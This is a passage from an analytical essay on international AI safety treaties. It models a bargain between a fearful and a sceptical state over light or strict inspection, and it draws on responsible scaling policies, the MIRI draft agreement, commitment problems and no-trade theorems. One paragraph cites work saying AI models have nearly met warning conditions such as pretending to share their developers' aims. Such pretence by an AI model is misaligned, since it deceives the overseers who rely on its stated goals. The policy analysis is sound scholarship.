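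His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer could release such a model only if determined users reliably failed to extract that advice from the released version, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. Because tests are imprecise, the developer could take these precautions when a model seemed close to the capability.

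Karnofsky wrote that such a commitment could be an appealing compromise between people who think a capability might emerge imminently and people who think it will take a very long time, if it ever comes. The first group would expect real safeguards soon, and the second would expect to do little more than run tests. This is very close to the bargain between F and S, but Karnofsky had in mind companies and their regulators, and the forecasts concerned when a capability would arrive. He thought the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination, but he did not propose it as a way for rival states to agree on inspecting each other.

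The idea spread quickly. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after the AI developer Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. They say these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's policy then met its first serious trigger in May 2025, when the company switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026), an Anthropic employee, reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort that included a randomised trial. He concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that models would visibly cross.

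In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not implement the required safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, governments had little interest in regulation, and no company could meet the hardest requirements alone. The company kept the safeguards it had already introduced, and it revised the policy again in May.

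F and S could learn from this that a trigger may be only partly met. Tests can rule out "safe" without establishing "dangerous", and someone then has to decide what the treaty requires. Anthropic chose caution, which in the model means accepting more false alarms for a higher r. Companies, like governments, are tempted to avoid setting off a trigger with burdensome consequences. Karnofsky thought the old policy's severe consequences had distorted the company's assessment of risk, and Williams and Freund describe the same incentive.

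The episode is weaker evidence about whether states would comply. Anthropic could rewrite its policy on its own, and a critic commented on Karnofsky's post that a promise one can change at any time is not a commitment. A state could escape a treaty only by withdrawing or cheating. Anthropic also argued that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead, and a treaty that bound both leading states would remove much of that problem.

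People may also get used to warnings as they arrive. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines conditions that someone might have set in 2020 for halting AI development, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims. It argues that AI has now met or nearly met these conditions, yet development has continued. Although nobody had committed to halting, this is a good reason to fix the trigger's meaning when the treaty is signed, before it can drift.

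### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The best-known conditional proposal for states is in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which reviews earlier treaty proposals and then lists its own provisions. The proposed treaty would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Government testing bodies, known as AI safety institutes, would set and revise that amount, and they or other public bodies would examine the models during development. If the institutes judged a model an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that its development paused. The United States and China would both need to join.

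Only the pause is conditional. Audits above the computing threshold apply from the start, as do the compliance checks, which include tracking chip sales, requiring cloud companies to report their customers' use, and routine or surprise inspections. Public examiners would see some of the models' inner workings. S might welcome a pause that it never expected to happen, but in the meantime it would have to accept the intrusive verification it objects to. In the terms of the example, this treaty is closer to permanent strict inspection than to light-first.

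Scholefield and colleagues also don't present it as a bargain between states with different forecasts. They acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely and how near the worst outcomes are, but they say they aim to combine measures that governments could adopt now with a structure that can adapt to research. They also write that an agreement may require a change in how the public and policymakers perceive risk, and they recommend reporting AI incidents partly to bring about that change. That is a plan to persuade S, whereas a contingent bargain would have to work while S remained unpersuaded.

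*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, another draft, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, comes closer to starting with light inspection. It includes a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building and builds up to full restrictions. It presents the stages as a way to act before the political will for a full agreement exists. But S could sign the first stage and stop there unless something observable obliges the parties to move to the next.

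### What the treaty would have to say

A light-first treaty could borrow parts from all of these, starting with declarations. Inspectors need to know where to go on the day the trigger fires and strict inspection begins, so each state would have to declare its advanced chips and large data centres from the start. MIRI proposes to gather chips into declared, monitored data centres and to allow any unmonitored facility no more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. F and S could adopt the declarations without MIRI's restrictions on research, and during light inspection, inspectors could count chips without learning what the chips were computing.

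Declarations may lose value over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms or training spread across many sites could make verification much harder. It also warns that its mechanisms would probably not withstand superintelligent AI, so strict inspection that starts late may not work at all.

The inspectors and their equipment would have to be ready before anyone needed them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term "secondary verification" for more costly and more reliable checks, such as sending inspectors or going through logs, that follow when the first monitors raise an alarm. It lists how to do this realistically as a research question. The checks are meant for suspected violations, but the same staff and tools could serve a treaty whose trigger was a new capability. F and S might install monitoring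 devices in declared data centres and leave them switched off, agree on the inspectors by name, and rehearse. All this would raise the cost of light inspection, but in the model, at r = 0.9, S would still sign if that cost rose from 1 to about 7.

Choosing who rules that the trigger has fired is harder. If each state judged its own models, neither could safely rely on the other's ruling. If either state could fire the trigger just by declaring it, F could do so on the first day, and S would in effect have agreed to the permanent strict inspection it had rejected. Safety institutes have the expertise, but Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that each institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction.

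A joint panel with neutral members seems the least bad choice, but it would need a narrow question to decide. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that governments may disagree with an expert council about how much weight different risks deserve, and may see its power as a limit on their sovereignty. A panel that decided only whether a model had passed a named test under agreed conditions would give them less to object to. The treaty could also make strict inspection start provisionally if the panel had not ruled within, say, two weeks, so that no state would gain by stalling. This rule would cause more false alarms, but at r = 0.9, S could tolerate them in about 70% of non-decisive cases before it preferred no treaty.

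The duties would have to begin quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind, either of which could advance in secret. In its illustrative example, deterring a secret advance requires a 32% chance of discovering it while the other country can still respond. The detection formula for F and S gives the same figure with Gan's payoffs.

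At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that began two years later would need only 5.7 months. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries must monitor more intensively, and after month 18.9 the burden of the necessary monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits. That point comes at month 14.8 if restarting development takes one month, and at month 10.9 if it takes two.

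Gan gives both countries the same payoffs in the main example, and the model contains no disagreement about the future. A sceptical state would still matter, because the country that gains less from cooperation sets the limit on what both will give up for it. Cooperation is also harder between equal rivals such as F and S. It lasts until month 12.4 if a secret lead of 12 months is decisive, and never starts if six months is enough.

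These dates depend on invented payoffs, but the mechanism is plausible and complicates the plan to start with light inspection. Critch and Russell's formula gave a reason to relax inspection as years passed without a trigger, but growing computing power is a reason to tighten it over those years, or at least to make that growth a second trigger.

Finally, the treaty has to say how strict inspection ends. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. They mostly provide for a state that wants to leave early. Finke recommends a five-year agreement to limit AI, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.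 A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build.

Both rules would need changes for F and S. Four months' notice would let a state that saw the trigger coming leave before strict inspection had achieved much. The treaty could suspend the right to withdraw once the trigger fired. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a partial precedent, since a state that gives notice during an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict ends. Finke expects some signatories to fear AI more than others and would therefore have them agree on the conditions for relaxation later. In a light-first treaty, that would amount to a promise to renegotiate, with S eager to end strict inspection and F reluctant.

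F and S could instead settle it at signature by agreeing that strict inspection would lapse after a fixed period unless the panel found that the danger remained. If a false alarm led to strict inspection for only a fifth of the treaty's term, the cost of a false alarm would fall from 10 to 2.8. S would then accept ten percentage points more false alarms in exchange for about 4 points on r instead of 19, and F could have the more sensitive trigger it wanted.

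## The objection that a decisive winner cannot be made to pay, and strict inspection first

A light-first treaty requires little of the parties at signature and a great deal once the trigger fires, when one of them may be months away from being able to ignore its rival. The worked bargain represented this danger with the compliance rate h, and the detection model suggests how low h could fall. That model assumed that whoever detected a violation could still deny the cheat its prize. A leader that openly turns inspectors away is certain to be caught, so deterrence depends on whether anyone can stop it. With the model's prize of 100 and penalty of 4, the leader can expect to gain by refusing if it has a better than 4% chance of not being stopped.

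### Promises by a state that expects to grow stronger

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is so destructive that some peaceful settlement would leave both sides better off. Part of his answer is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep the settlement. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because strategies such as tit-for-tat rely on the victim to punish a cheat in the next round, and here the victim would be dead. A decisive advantage in AI could likewise leave the loser unable to punish a broken promise, which would remove one of the winner's usual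 reasons for keeping it.

The problem also arises when one state is gaining strength. Before 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise not to push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary. Fearon argues that such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, since a stronger Russia could have pushed harder and Austria would have had to give way. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, but it made Berlin more willing to risk one. In the model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if neither state is greedy or misinformed. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the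 rising state is dominant.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that a bargain fails when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides would save by not fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of what the states are fighting over, and the states are patient, this means a rise of more than 25 percentage points in the rising state's chance of winning. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough to make the bargain fail.

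This is some comfort to nuclear powers, although *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the approach of superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The same point is less comforting about inspection. Turning inspectors away destroys very little, so a much smaller gain in power could make refusal worthwhile than would make war worthwhile.

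Powell's condition also suggests the problem is worst in a fast takeoff. If the same total gain is spread over ten years, the gain in any one year may stay within the limit. In a related model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, two states bargaining over territory never fight as long as small concessions change the balance of power only slightly. A sudden shift in that balance, such as one caused by the loss of a mountain pass, can bring war if it is big enough. A treaty might therefore hold better if it tightened inspection in many small steps, none of which required the leader to give up much, but a three-month takeoff would leave no time for them.

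The objection assumes that the leader is nearly out of reach when the trigger fires. If the trigger fires early, the other state can still impose sanctions, cut off the leader's chip supply or threaten harsher measures. An earlier trigger should therefore raise h as well as r, but it would also cause more false alarms.

### Why F would trust the trigger least

F may also expect too little warning, as noted in the worked bargain. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligent AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in capability. If progress were gradual, other states would see where the race was heading and could copy, sabotage or attack the leading project before it finished. They accept that a leader might pull away slowly, but think this less likely. A state that agrees with them will expect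 most of the dangerous cases to develop quickly.

This could make the two states' estimates of r differ widely. Suppose both think that the trigger would give timely warning in 30% of fast decisive takeoffs and 90% of slow ones. F puts the chance of decisive AI at 50%, with 40 points for fast takeoffs and 10 for slow ones, so its r is 0.42. S puts it at 5%, with 1 point for fast takeoffs and 4 for slow ones, so its r is 0.78. At 0.42, F would sign a light-first treaty only if it expected at least 85% compliance, and it has most reason to doubt compliance in the fast takeoffs that lower its estimate of r.

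### Bets on the end of the world

Bets on a catastrophe have the same problem, because nobody will be left to pay the winner. On Econlib (2012), the economist Garett Jones suggested a remedy he called an "uninsurance policy". The person who expects disaster collects money now and pays out only if things turn out fine.

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Under the terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) announced a second bet on the same lines, in which Greg Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500. Caplan summarizes the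 method as the optimist prepaying the pessimist.

These bets are weaker evidence of the parties' forecasts than they seem. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in a comment on the first bet how it differed from an ordinary loan, and Caplan regarded it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year. *Doom loans* calculates that receiving $100 now and repaying $200 in ten years is equivalent to borrowing at 7.18% a year. Colbourn's terms imply a rate of roughly 20% after inflation, which suggests a stronger belief or a greater need for cash. Yudkowsky said his own bet did not necessarily express a firm view, because he was half-jokingly trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning.

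Paying the pessimist first leaves the optimist with the risk of default, since someone who expects the world to end has good reason to spend the money. Jones thought the hard part was convincing the other side that one is trustworthy, and suggested collateral. But a pessimist who sets aside enough to guarantee repayment gains little from receiving the money early. A commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* objected that it made no sense to lock up twice the stake to receive the stake.

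### Strict inspection as the advance payment

In an AI treaty, F is the pessimist, and it wants inspection in advance rather than the money Yudkowsky wanted. S would accept strict inspection from the first day, and F would compensate S at the end if AI had not proved decisive. S would have to perform while neither state was dominant, and F would owe money only if that was still true at the end. F would also avoid the collateral problem, because it could enjoy the security from inspection without setting any of it aside for repayment.

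In the worked example, strict inspection costs each state 10 and S needs compensation of 2. If F pays that unconditionally, its total cost is 12. If F owes compensation only when AI has not proved decisive, S sees a 95% chance of being paid and asks for 2/0.95, or about 2.1. F sees a 50% chance of having to pay, so its expected payment is about 1.05 and its expected total cost is about 11.05. F then prefers light-first only if r exceeds about 0.88, assuming perfect compliance. If F thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the states will break their word, the threshold rises to about 0.98.

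| How F compensates S | F's expected total | F prefers light-first if r × h exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at signature, unconditionally | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 2.1 at the end, if AI has not proved decisive | 11.05 | 0.88 |
| 0.21 a year for ten years, stopping if AI proves decisive | 11.4 | 0.87 |
| 4.2 at the end, because S thinks F may well default | 12.1 | 0.86 |

In the third row, each state expects the yearly chance of decisive AI to stay constant. In the last row, S thinks F is 50% likely to default, although F intends to pay.

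Making the payment contingent saves F less than 1, so the bet adds little. Starting with strict inspection helps more, because less depends on trust. S loses about 2 if F defaults on a strict-first treaty, whereas F may lose 100 if S turns inspectors away under a light-first one.

F may not even get the small saving. If strict inspection stops everyone from building decisive AI, AI will never prove decisive, and F will owe the money even if its fears were justified, bringing its total to about 12.1. The states could instead cancel the debt when AI reached an agreed level of capability. They would then have to agree on a trigger after all, but with only 2.1 at stake.

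The simplest payment would be money. Tariff cuts might be easier for a legislature to approve, but F could reverse them later. Advanced chips might be worth more to S, but delivering them during the treaty would strengthen S in the race F feared.

Neither state would want the other to hold the payment until the end. F could refuse to hand it over, and S could keep it and expel the inspectors. A bank or government in a third country could hold a deposit, with instructions to release it to S on a fixed date unless a panel ruled that AI had proved decisive. Caplan and Yudkowsky chose a similar default, under which the world counts as not having ended if people still seem to be walking about and nobody definitely knows of a runaway AI. Yearly instalments would reduce the need for a deposit, since S could suspend inspections as soon as F missed a payment.

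### Why S may still refuse

At 2.1, S only breaks even, so it would presumably ask for more. It would ask for much more if it could have a light-first treaty instead. With r × h at 0.9, S expects to lose only 2.3 under light-first, so F would have to promise it about 8.1 to accept strict-first. F would expect that promise to cost about 4, bringing its total to 14, compared with 10.3 under light-first. The states should therefore choose light-first when warnings and promises are reliable. Once r × h falls below about 0.82, F can pay S enough to make strict-first better for both. With an unconditional payment, that threshold was 0.75.

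Money may also be the wrong kind of compensation. Fearon describes another commitment problem, in which a concession changes the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, because it feared he would use them to press for more. A bloody war followed. Letting inspectors into S's data centres could be a concession of this kind, because F cannot credibly promise to forget what they learn.

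If S lost less than 8 from strict inspection, it would prefer strict inspection to no treaty even without a payment, which would resolve both difficulties. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the clusters that might train superintelligence apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could check the clusters without seeing the military computers. They think this separation makes it feasible to control superintelligence projects, whereas civilian and military uses of AI in general are too entangled to inspect safely. They concede that this depends on superintelligence training staying in very large data centres.

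S might also accept strict inspection if it lasted for only part of the treaty. Suppose light inspection with a trigger replaced it halfway through the term. If r × h is 0.7 and the yearly chance of decisive AI is constant, S expects to lose about 6.4, ignoring false alarms, and would sign without compensation. F expects to lose about 13.7, which is more than it would lose by paying for strict inspection throughout but less than the 19.4 it would lose under light-first. S could enforce the relaxation itself by no longer admitting extra inspectors from the agreed date, whereas F cannot force S to accept tighter inspection. The weakness is that more computing power will be available for a secret programme by the time inspection is relaxed, which was Gan's reason for tightening inspection over time.

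### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the most detailed proposal for starting with strict measures. It rejects the suggestion that states wait and pause later, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. It also argues that states must stop before anyone has trained such a system, because once one exists, a treaty has to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which takes more invasive measures. This is a serious objection to any treaty that starts with light measures and tightens them based on a test of a finished model. The drafters of such a treaty could set the test at a lower level of capability, but they would have to guess how much lower.

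Waiting would also make inspection harder. Chips would spread, and governments might build secret facilities as they recognized the stakes. The draft cites research finding that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, if strict inspection began after five years, inspectors would have to look for clusters less than 1/200 of the original size.

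The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, which is less than several well-known models of 2025 used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would see the training code and data. States would have 120 days to gather their large chip clusters into declared facilities, and would have to restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. This goes well beyond the strict inspection in the worked example, because it limits what the parties may build as well as checking it. It also comes closer to Fearon's remedy for a commitment problem, in which the rising state limits or gives away the sources of its new strength.

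The terms for withdrawal take the same approach. A departing state would give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The commentary suggests stronger measures that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, build chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or place important data centres in third countries that could seize them. These measures could also raise h in a light-first treaty, since the follower would no longer have to rely on the leader's goodwill. But a state that objects to foreign inspectors is unlikely to let another country disable its chips.

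The draft is weaker where it relies on agreement between the two leading states. Its governing council would initially consist of the United States and China and act by consensus, so either could block a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), even one on its own territory. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. This is a small light-first provision, and the leader could end it by withholding approval just when the follower needed it. The draft partly makes up for this by keeping inspectors at declared facilities, supporting each side's own intelligence gathering, and authorising sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against violators.

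The draft describes a hypothetical staged version, which it does not recommend. The two countries would first declare that they would not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips. In the second stage, they would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only in the third stage. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have announced resembles part of the second stage. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that an alarming crisis, public pressure or a better understanding among policymakers might prompt rapid action.

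S would probably object most to the conditions for ending the limits in MIRI's draft. These might include a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue intended goals) with years of proven success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. The details remain open, and the agreement has no expiry date, unlike the five-year term that Finke recommends. Under the kind of strict-first treaty that F and S would need, years without decisive AI would count in favour of relaxing inspection. They would not under MIRI's draft, because its limits are meant to prevent decisive AI, and the absence of decisive AI might only show that the limits were working. S could therefore be right that progress is slow and still live under strict inspection for decades.

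### Whether belief in decisive AI is a reason not to race

Katzke and Futerman question how much inspection F needs. They argue that an American race to superintelligence would be extremely dangerous under the same two assumptions used to justify it: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed and put their survival first. A rival that expected to lose everything might attack the project before it finished. An advance fast enough to defeat every army would also leave little time to learn how to control the system. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over their own country too, which could end the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

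They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is doing the same is greater than one in nine. So verification could be far from perfect and still work. In the detection model, by contrast, F needed to catch 93% of violations.

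The two results differ because the detection model gives a successful cheat a payoff of 100, whereas in Katzke and Futerman's game a state that races alone is worse off than if it had kept the agreement. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, their trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would race whatever it expected the other to do. Which game states face therefore depends largely on whether governments believe they could control what they built and survive their rivals' reaction. Fearon's view gives some grounds for optimism about trust dilemmas, since two states should find it easy to talk their way to the better outcome if coordination is their only problem.

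Another of their examples shows how a cautious government might still race. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build the technology, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. Inspection that cut the risk of China building it below 10% would reverse the decision.

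Their argument also favours inspecting early over promising to inspect later. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's incentives when its survival is at stake. Verification doesn't have to change those incentives, only show each state that the other is still holding back. Under a strict-first treaty, inspectors are already in place at the most dangerous moment, when a light-first treaty would still be relying on the promise of later inspection.

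But the argument can persuade only a state that shares F's forecast. S expects a slow takeoff, so it sees little danger of a sudden loss of control or a desperate attack by a rival, and it would go on developing AI as an ordinary technology. If F is right, S could gain a decisive lead without having decided to race. F can therefore accept everything Katzke and Futerman say about why racing is foolish and still want strict inspection of S.

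## The objection that rivals should not bet against each other

F and S may disagree about the odds that AI will be decisive because each has seen evidence that the other has not. In that case, each government should ask why its rival is willing to sign. Sebenius, who with Lax recommends trading on different forecasts, also helped to show when such trades fail. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models two people who start with the same prior, differ only in their private information, and know what kinds of evidence the other might have seen. If they discuss a proposed bet, their replies reveal enough of that evidence for one of them to turn it down.

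### Four acceptances and a refusal

Suppose, for this example only, that F and S share a prior. Each has a secret score from 1 to 100 for its laboratories' progress, and every score is equally likely. The trigger will fire if the two scores add up to more than 100. The governments consider a bet in which S pays F 1 if the trigger fires and F pays S 1 if it does not. They take turns replying, and each accepts only if it thinks it has a better-than-even chance of winning.

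F's score is 90 and S's is 4, so F gives the trigger a 90% chance and S gives it 4%. Before they saw their scores, both would have said about 50%.

| Reply | Government | Its chance of winning | Answer | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | 90% | Accepts | F's score is at least 51 |
| 2 | S | 92% | Accepts | S's score is at most 24 |
| 3 | F | 58% | Accepts | F's score is at least 89 |
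| 4 | S | 67% | Accepts | S's score is at most 5 |
| 5 | F | 0% | Refuses | |

F's first acceptance shows that its score is above 50, since a lower or equal score would not have given it a better than even chance of winning. S still likes the bet and accepts, but this shows that S's score is low, which makes F less likely to win. After S accepts again, F knows that the scores cannot add up to more than 100. With other scores the talks could last longer, but one side always refuses by the eighth reply.

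A survey by Koessler (2000) retells an example from Geanakoplos and Sebenius in which the players also accept a bet four times before one refuses. Refusing is reasonable given that player's evidence, but the evidence is misleading and the player would have won.

Careful bettors can see that a bet isn't worth taking without discussing it first. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) gives an example in which two people are offered a bet, and each has private evidence that suggests a two-thirds chance of winning. If they take that evidence at face value, both accept. They also accept if each considers only whether the other is likely to agree. But if each works out which evidence would make the other agree, and knows that the other is doing the same, they find that the bet can go ahead only when their chances are even, so anyone who even slightly dislikes risk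 will decline.

Two related results are better known. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior cannot disagree about a probability once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Milgrom and Stokey proved that if an arrangement is already efficient, so that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, new private information cannot lead to a trade that everyone wants.

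### What a generous offer reveals

States could draw similar inferences during treaty talks. Suppose F's officials have seen unreleased models that alarmed them. Under the strict-first treaty, F compensates S only if AI has not proved decisive, and S would ask for about 2.1. If F readily offers 8, S should wonder whether F has seen something that makes it doubt it will ever have to pay.

That inference could end a pure bet, but it might help this treaty, because the offer would lead S to value inspection more, even as S valued F's promise of money less. If S's probability of decisive AI rose from 5% to just over 8%, S would prefer strict inspection to no treaty even without payment. That rise would not take much evidence. By Bayes' rule, S would only need to think F is 1.75 times as likely to make such an offer when decisive AI is coming as when it is not.

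The no-trade theorem does not rule out this treaty, because having no treaty is not an efficient starting point. In the worked bargain, each state does better under light-first with full compliance and r of at least 0.40 than under no treaty, whatever probability that state assigns to AI being decisive. Learning more about that probability alone therefore could not make a state refuse.

An offer that reveals who is ahead is more dangerous. The worked bargain did not distinguish between the winner and loser of a race. Suppose that, without a treaty, decisive AI costs the winner 10 and the loser 120, which averages to the 65 used there. A state asked to accept inspection might infer that its rival is behind and decide to keep racing. If r is 0.9, compliance is full and the other costs are unchanged, F would still sign unless it was more than 95% sure of winning. A hint in the negotiations would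 not make F that sure, though good intelligence about the rival's best models might.

A government may also withhold a good offer for fear of what it would reveal. Koessler describes a proposal by Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff for mediators who speak to each party separately, so that they can pass on a message without making it common knowledge. For F and S, a mediator could collect acceptable terms in private and announce only a deal that both would accept. If no such deal existed, neither side would learn exactly what the other had offered. But if the mediator announced a deal, each side would know that the other had accepted it and could still ask why.

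### Different secrets or different priors

The argument about revealing replies loses its force if F and S started with different priors. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, treats it as well known that people with different priors can gamble with each other. International relations theorists disagree about whether to assume that states have different priors.

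Smith and Stam (2006) defended a model of war that they had published two years earlier, in which two nations bargain while holding different priors about which of them would win if they fought to the finish. They held that states can have different views of how the world works, and so interpret the same information differently. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, argued that differing priors explain little, and that saying nations fight because their priors differ is close to saying that they fight because they like to. They reasoned that if the different views come from education, culture or experience, they come from information, and a model with a common prior can include them. Otherwise, it is unclear what the different views represent.

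Fey and Ramsay also show that the same news can lead two rational states that share a prior to different forecasts. In their example, six situations are equally likely, and country A would win a war against country B in situations 1 and 2. The true situation is 2. A knows only that it is 2, 5 or 6, while B knows only that it is 2, 3 or 5, so both give A a one in three chance of winning. Then both learn that it is not 3. A had already ruled out 3, so its forecast does not change. B is left with 2 and 5, so it now gives A an even chance.

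Two governments with the same priors could read the same alarming test result and move further apart in their estimates. Disagreement that survived a long and honest discussion would be better evidence that their priors differed. Koessler reports a proof that two people with a common prior who keep exchanging their probabilities will reach the same figure after a finite number of rounds. But governments don't usually exchange honest probabilities, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether F and S disagreed because they had different priors or because they had different private information.

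Fey and Ramsay accept that a model with different priors can be mathematically consistent, and assuming different priors seems reasonable for AI. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, point out that nobody can determine the probability of a war in the Middle East next year the way they can for a fair coin toss. They also take the large volume of trade in financial markets, despite the no-trade theorems, as a sign that beliefs differ. F and S have no earlier AI takeoffs to calculate a frequency from, so they could both examine the same evidence carefully and still have different priors.

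However, some apparent differences in priors may be mistakes. Geanakoplos shows that people who process information badly can behave as if their priors differed. In one of his examples, a bet wins in one situation, with probability 3/7, and loses in two others, with probability 2/7 each. The bettor recognises the winning situation when it occurs. In either losing situation, he fails to notice that the good news is missing and still thinks he will probably win. He therefore bets every time and loses an average of one-seventh of his stake. A ministry that overlooked the absence of expected warning signs, or of expected progress, could make a similar mistake and persuade its government to accept a bad treaty.

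Different priors also help more with the first deal than with later ones. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem holds even if traders disagree about how likely an event is, provided they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were coming and if it were not. F and S could use their different priors to reach an efficient treaty, then find that no later secret discovery led to an amendment both would accept. This is another reason to fix the contingent terms at signature.

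### Why suspicion remains

States with different priors can also have secrets. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, models two people who have different priors and each see a private signal about the event. A bet goes ahead only if both accept, so each has to consider what the other must have seen to agree.

In his worked example, a signal can take any value between 0 and 1, and high values are more likely if the event is going to happen. The two people never bet unless one's prior odds are more than four times the other's. F and S easily meet this condition, because F's 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and S's 5% is odds of 1 to 19. They would not meet it if F's forecast were 17%, even though that is more than three times S's.

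Suspicion would prevent many bets even between states as far apart as F and S. Suppose an outsider offers them a bet at odds of about 4.4 to 1 against the event, which is midway between their priors on a ratio scale. Without private signals, both would always accept. If each saw a signal but ignored what the other might know, they would bet 64% of the time. If each also allowed for the other's signal, they would bet 45% of the time.

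A better offer may not help. Morris shows that when signals can take only a limited number of values, slightly improving one person's odds can make that person less willing to bet. At the new odds, the other person may accept only with stronger evidence, so their acceptance is a stronger sign that the first person would lose. Similarly, S could become more suspicious if F improved its offer.

These results concern bets in which one side wins what the other loses. De Clippel and colleagues study negotiations in which both parties can gain from a deal. In their example, a laptop maker and a chip supplier each know only whether their own parts will be old or new. A laptop with new parts and a new chip earns $15 million, one with old parts earns $12 million, and one with new parts and an old chip earns $9 million. Whichever parts they have, some division of the profit is better for both than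 no deal. De Clippel and colleagues find equilibria in which the parties always agree, and their results extend to parties with different priors. An inspection treaty that made both states safer would be more like the laptop deal than a bet, provided each side's private information could be verified in time.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Even if F and S both want to sign, an outsider might doubt that the treaty is good for them. Economists usually count a deal as an improvement if at least one party is better off and none is worse off, each in its own judgment. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people favour the same choice only because their beliefs conflict.

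Gilboa and colleagues give an example similar to the cake bet. Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it will, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. Each expects to end up with $1.33, although only two dollars are at stake. No single probability would lead both to expect a gain. Gilboa and colleagues contrast this with trade in fruit, where a person who prefers apples and a person who prefers bananas can both gain from a swap without either being wrong about anything.

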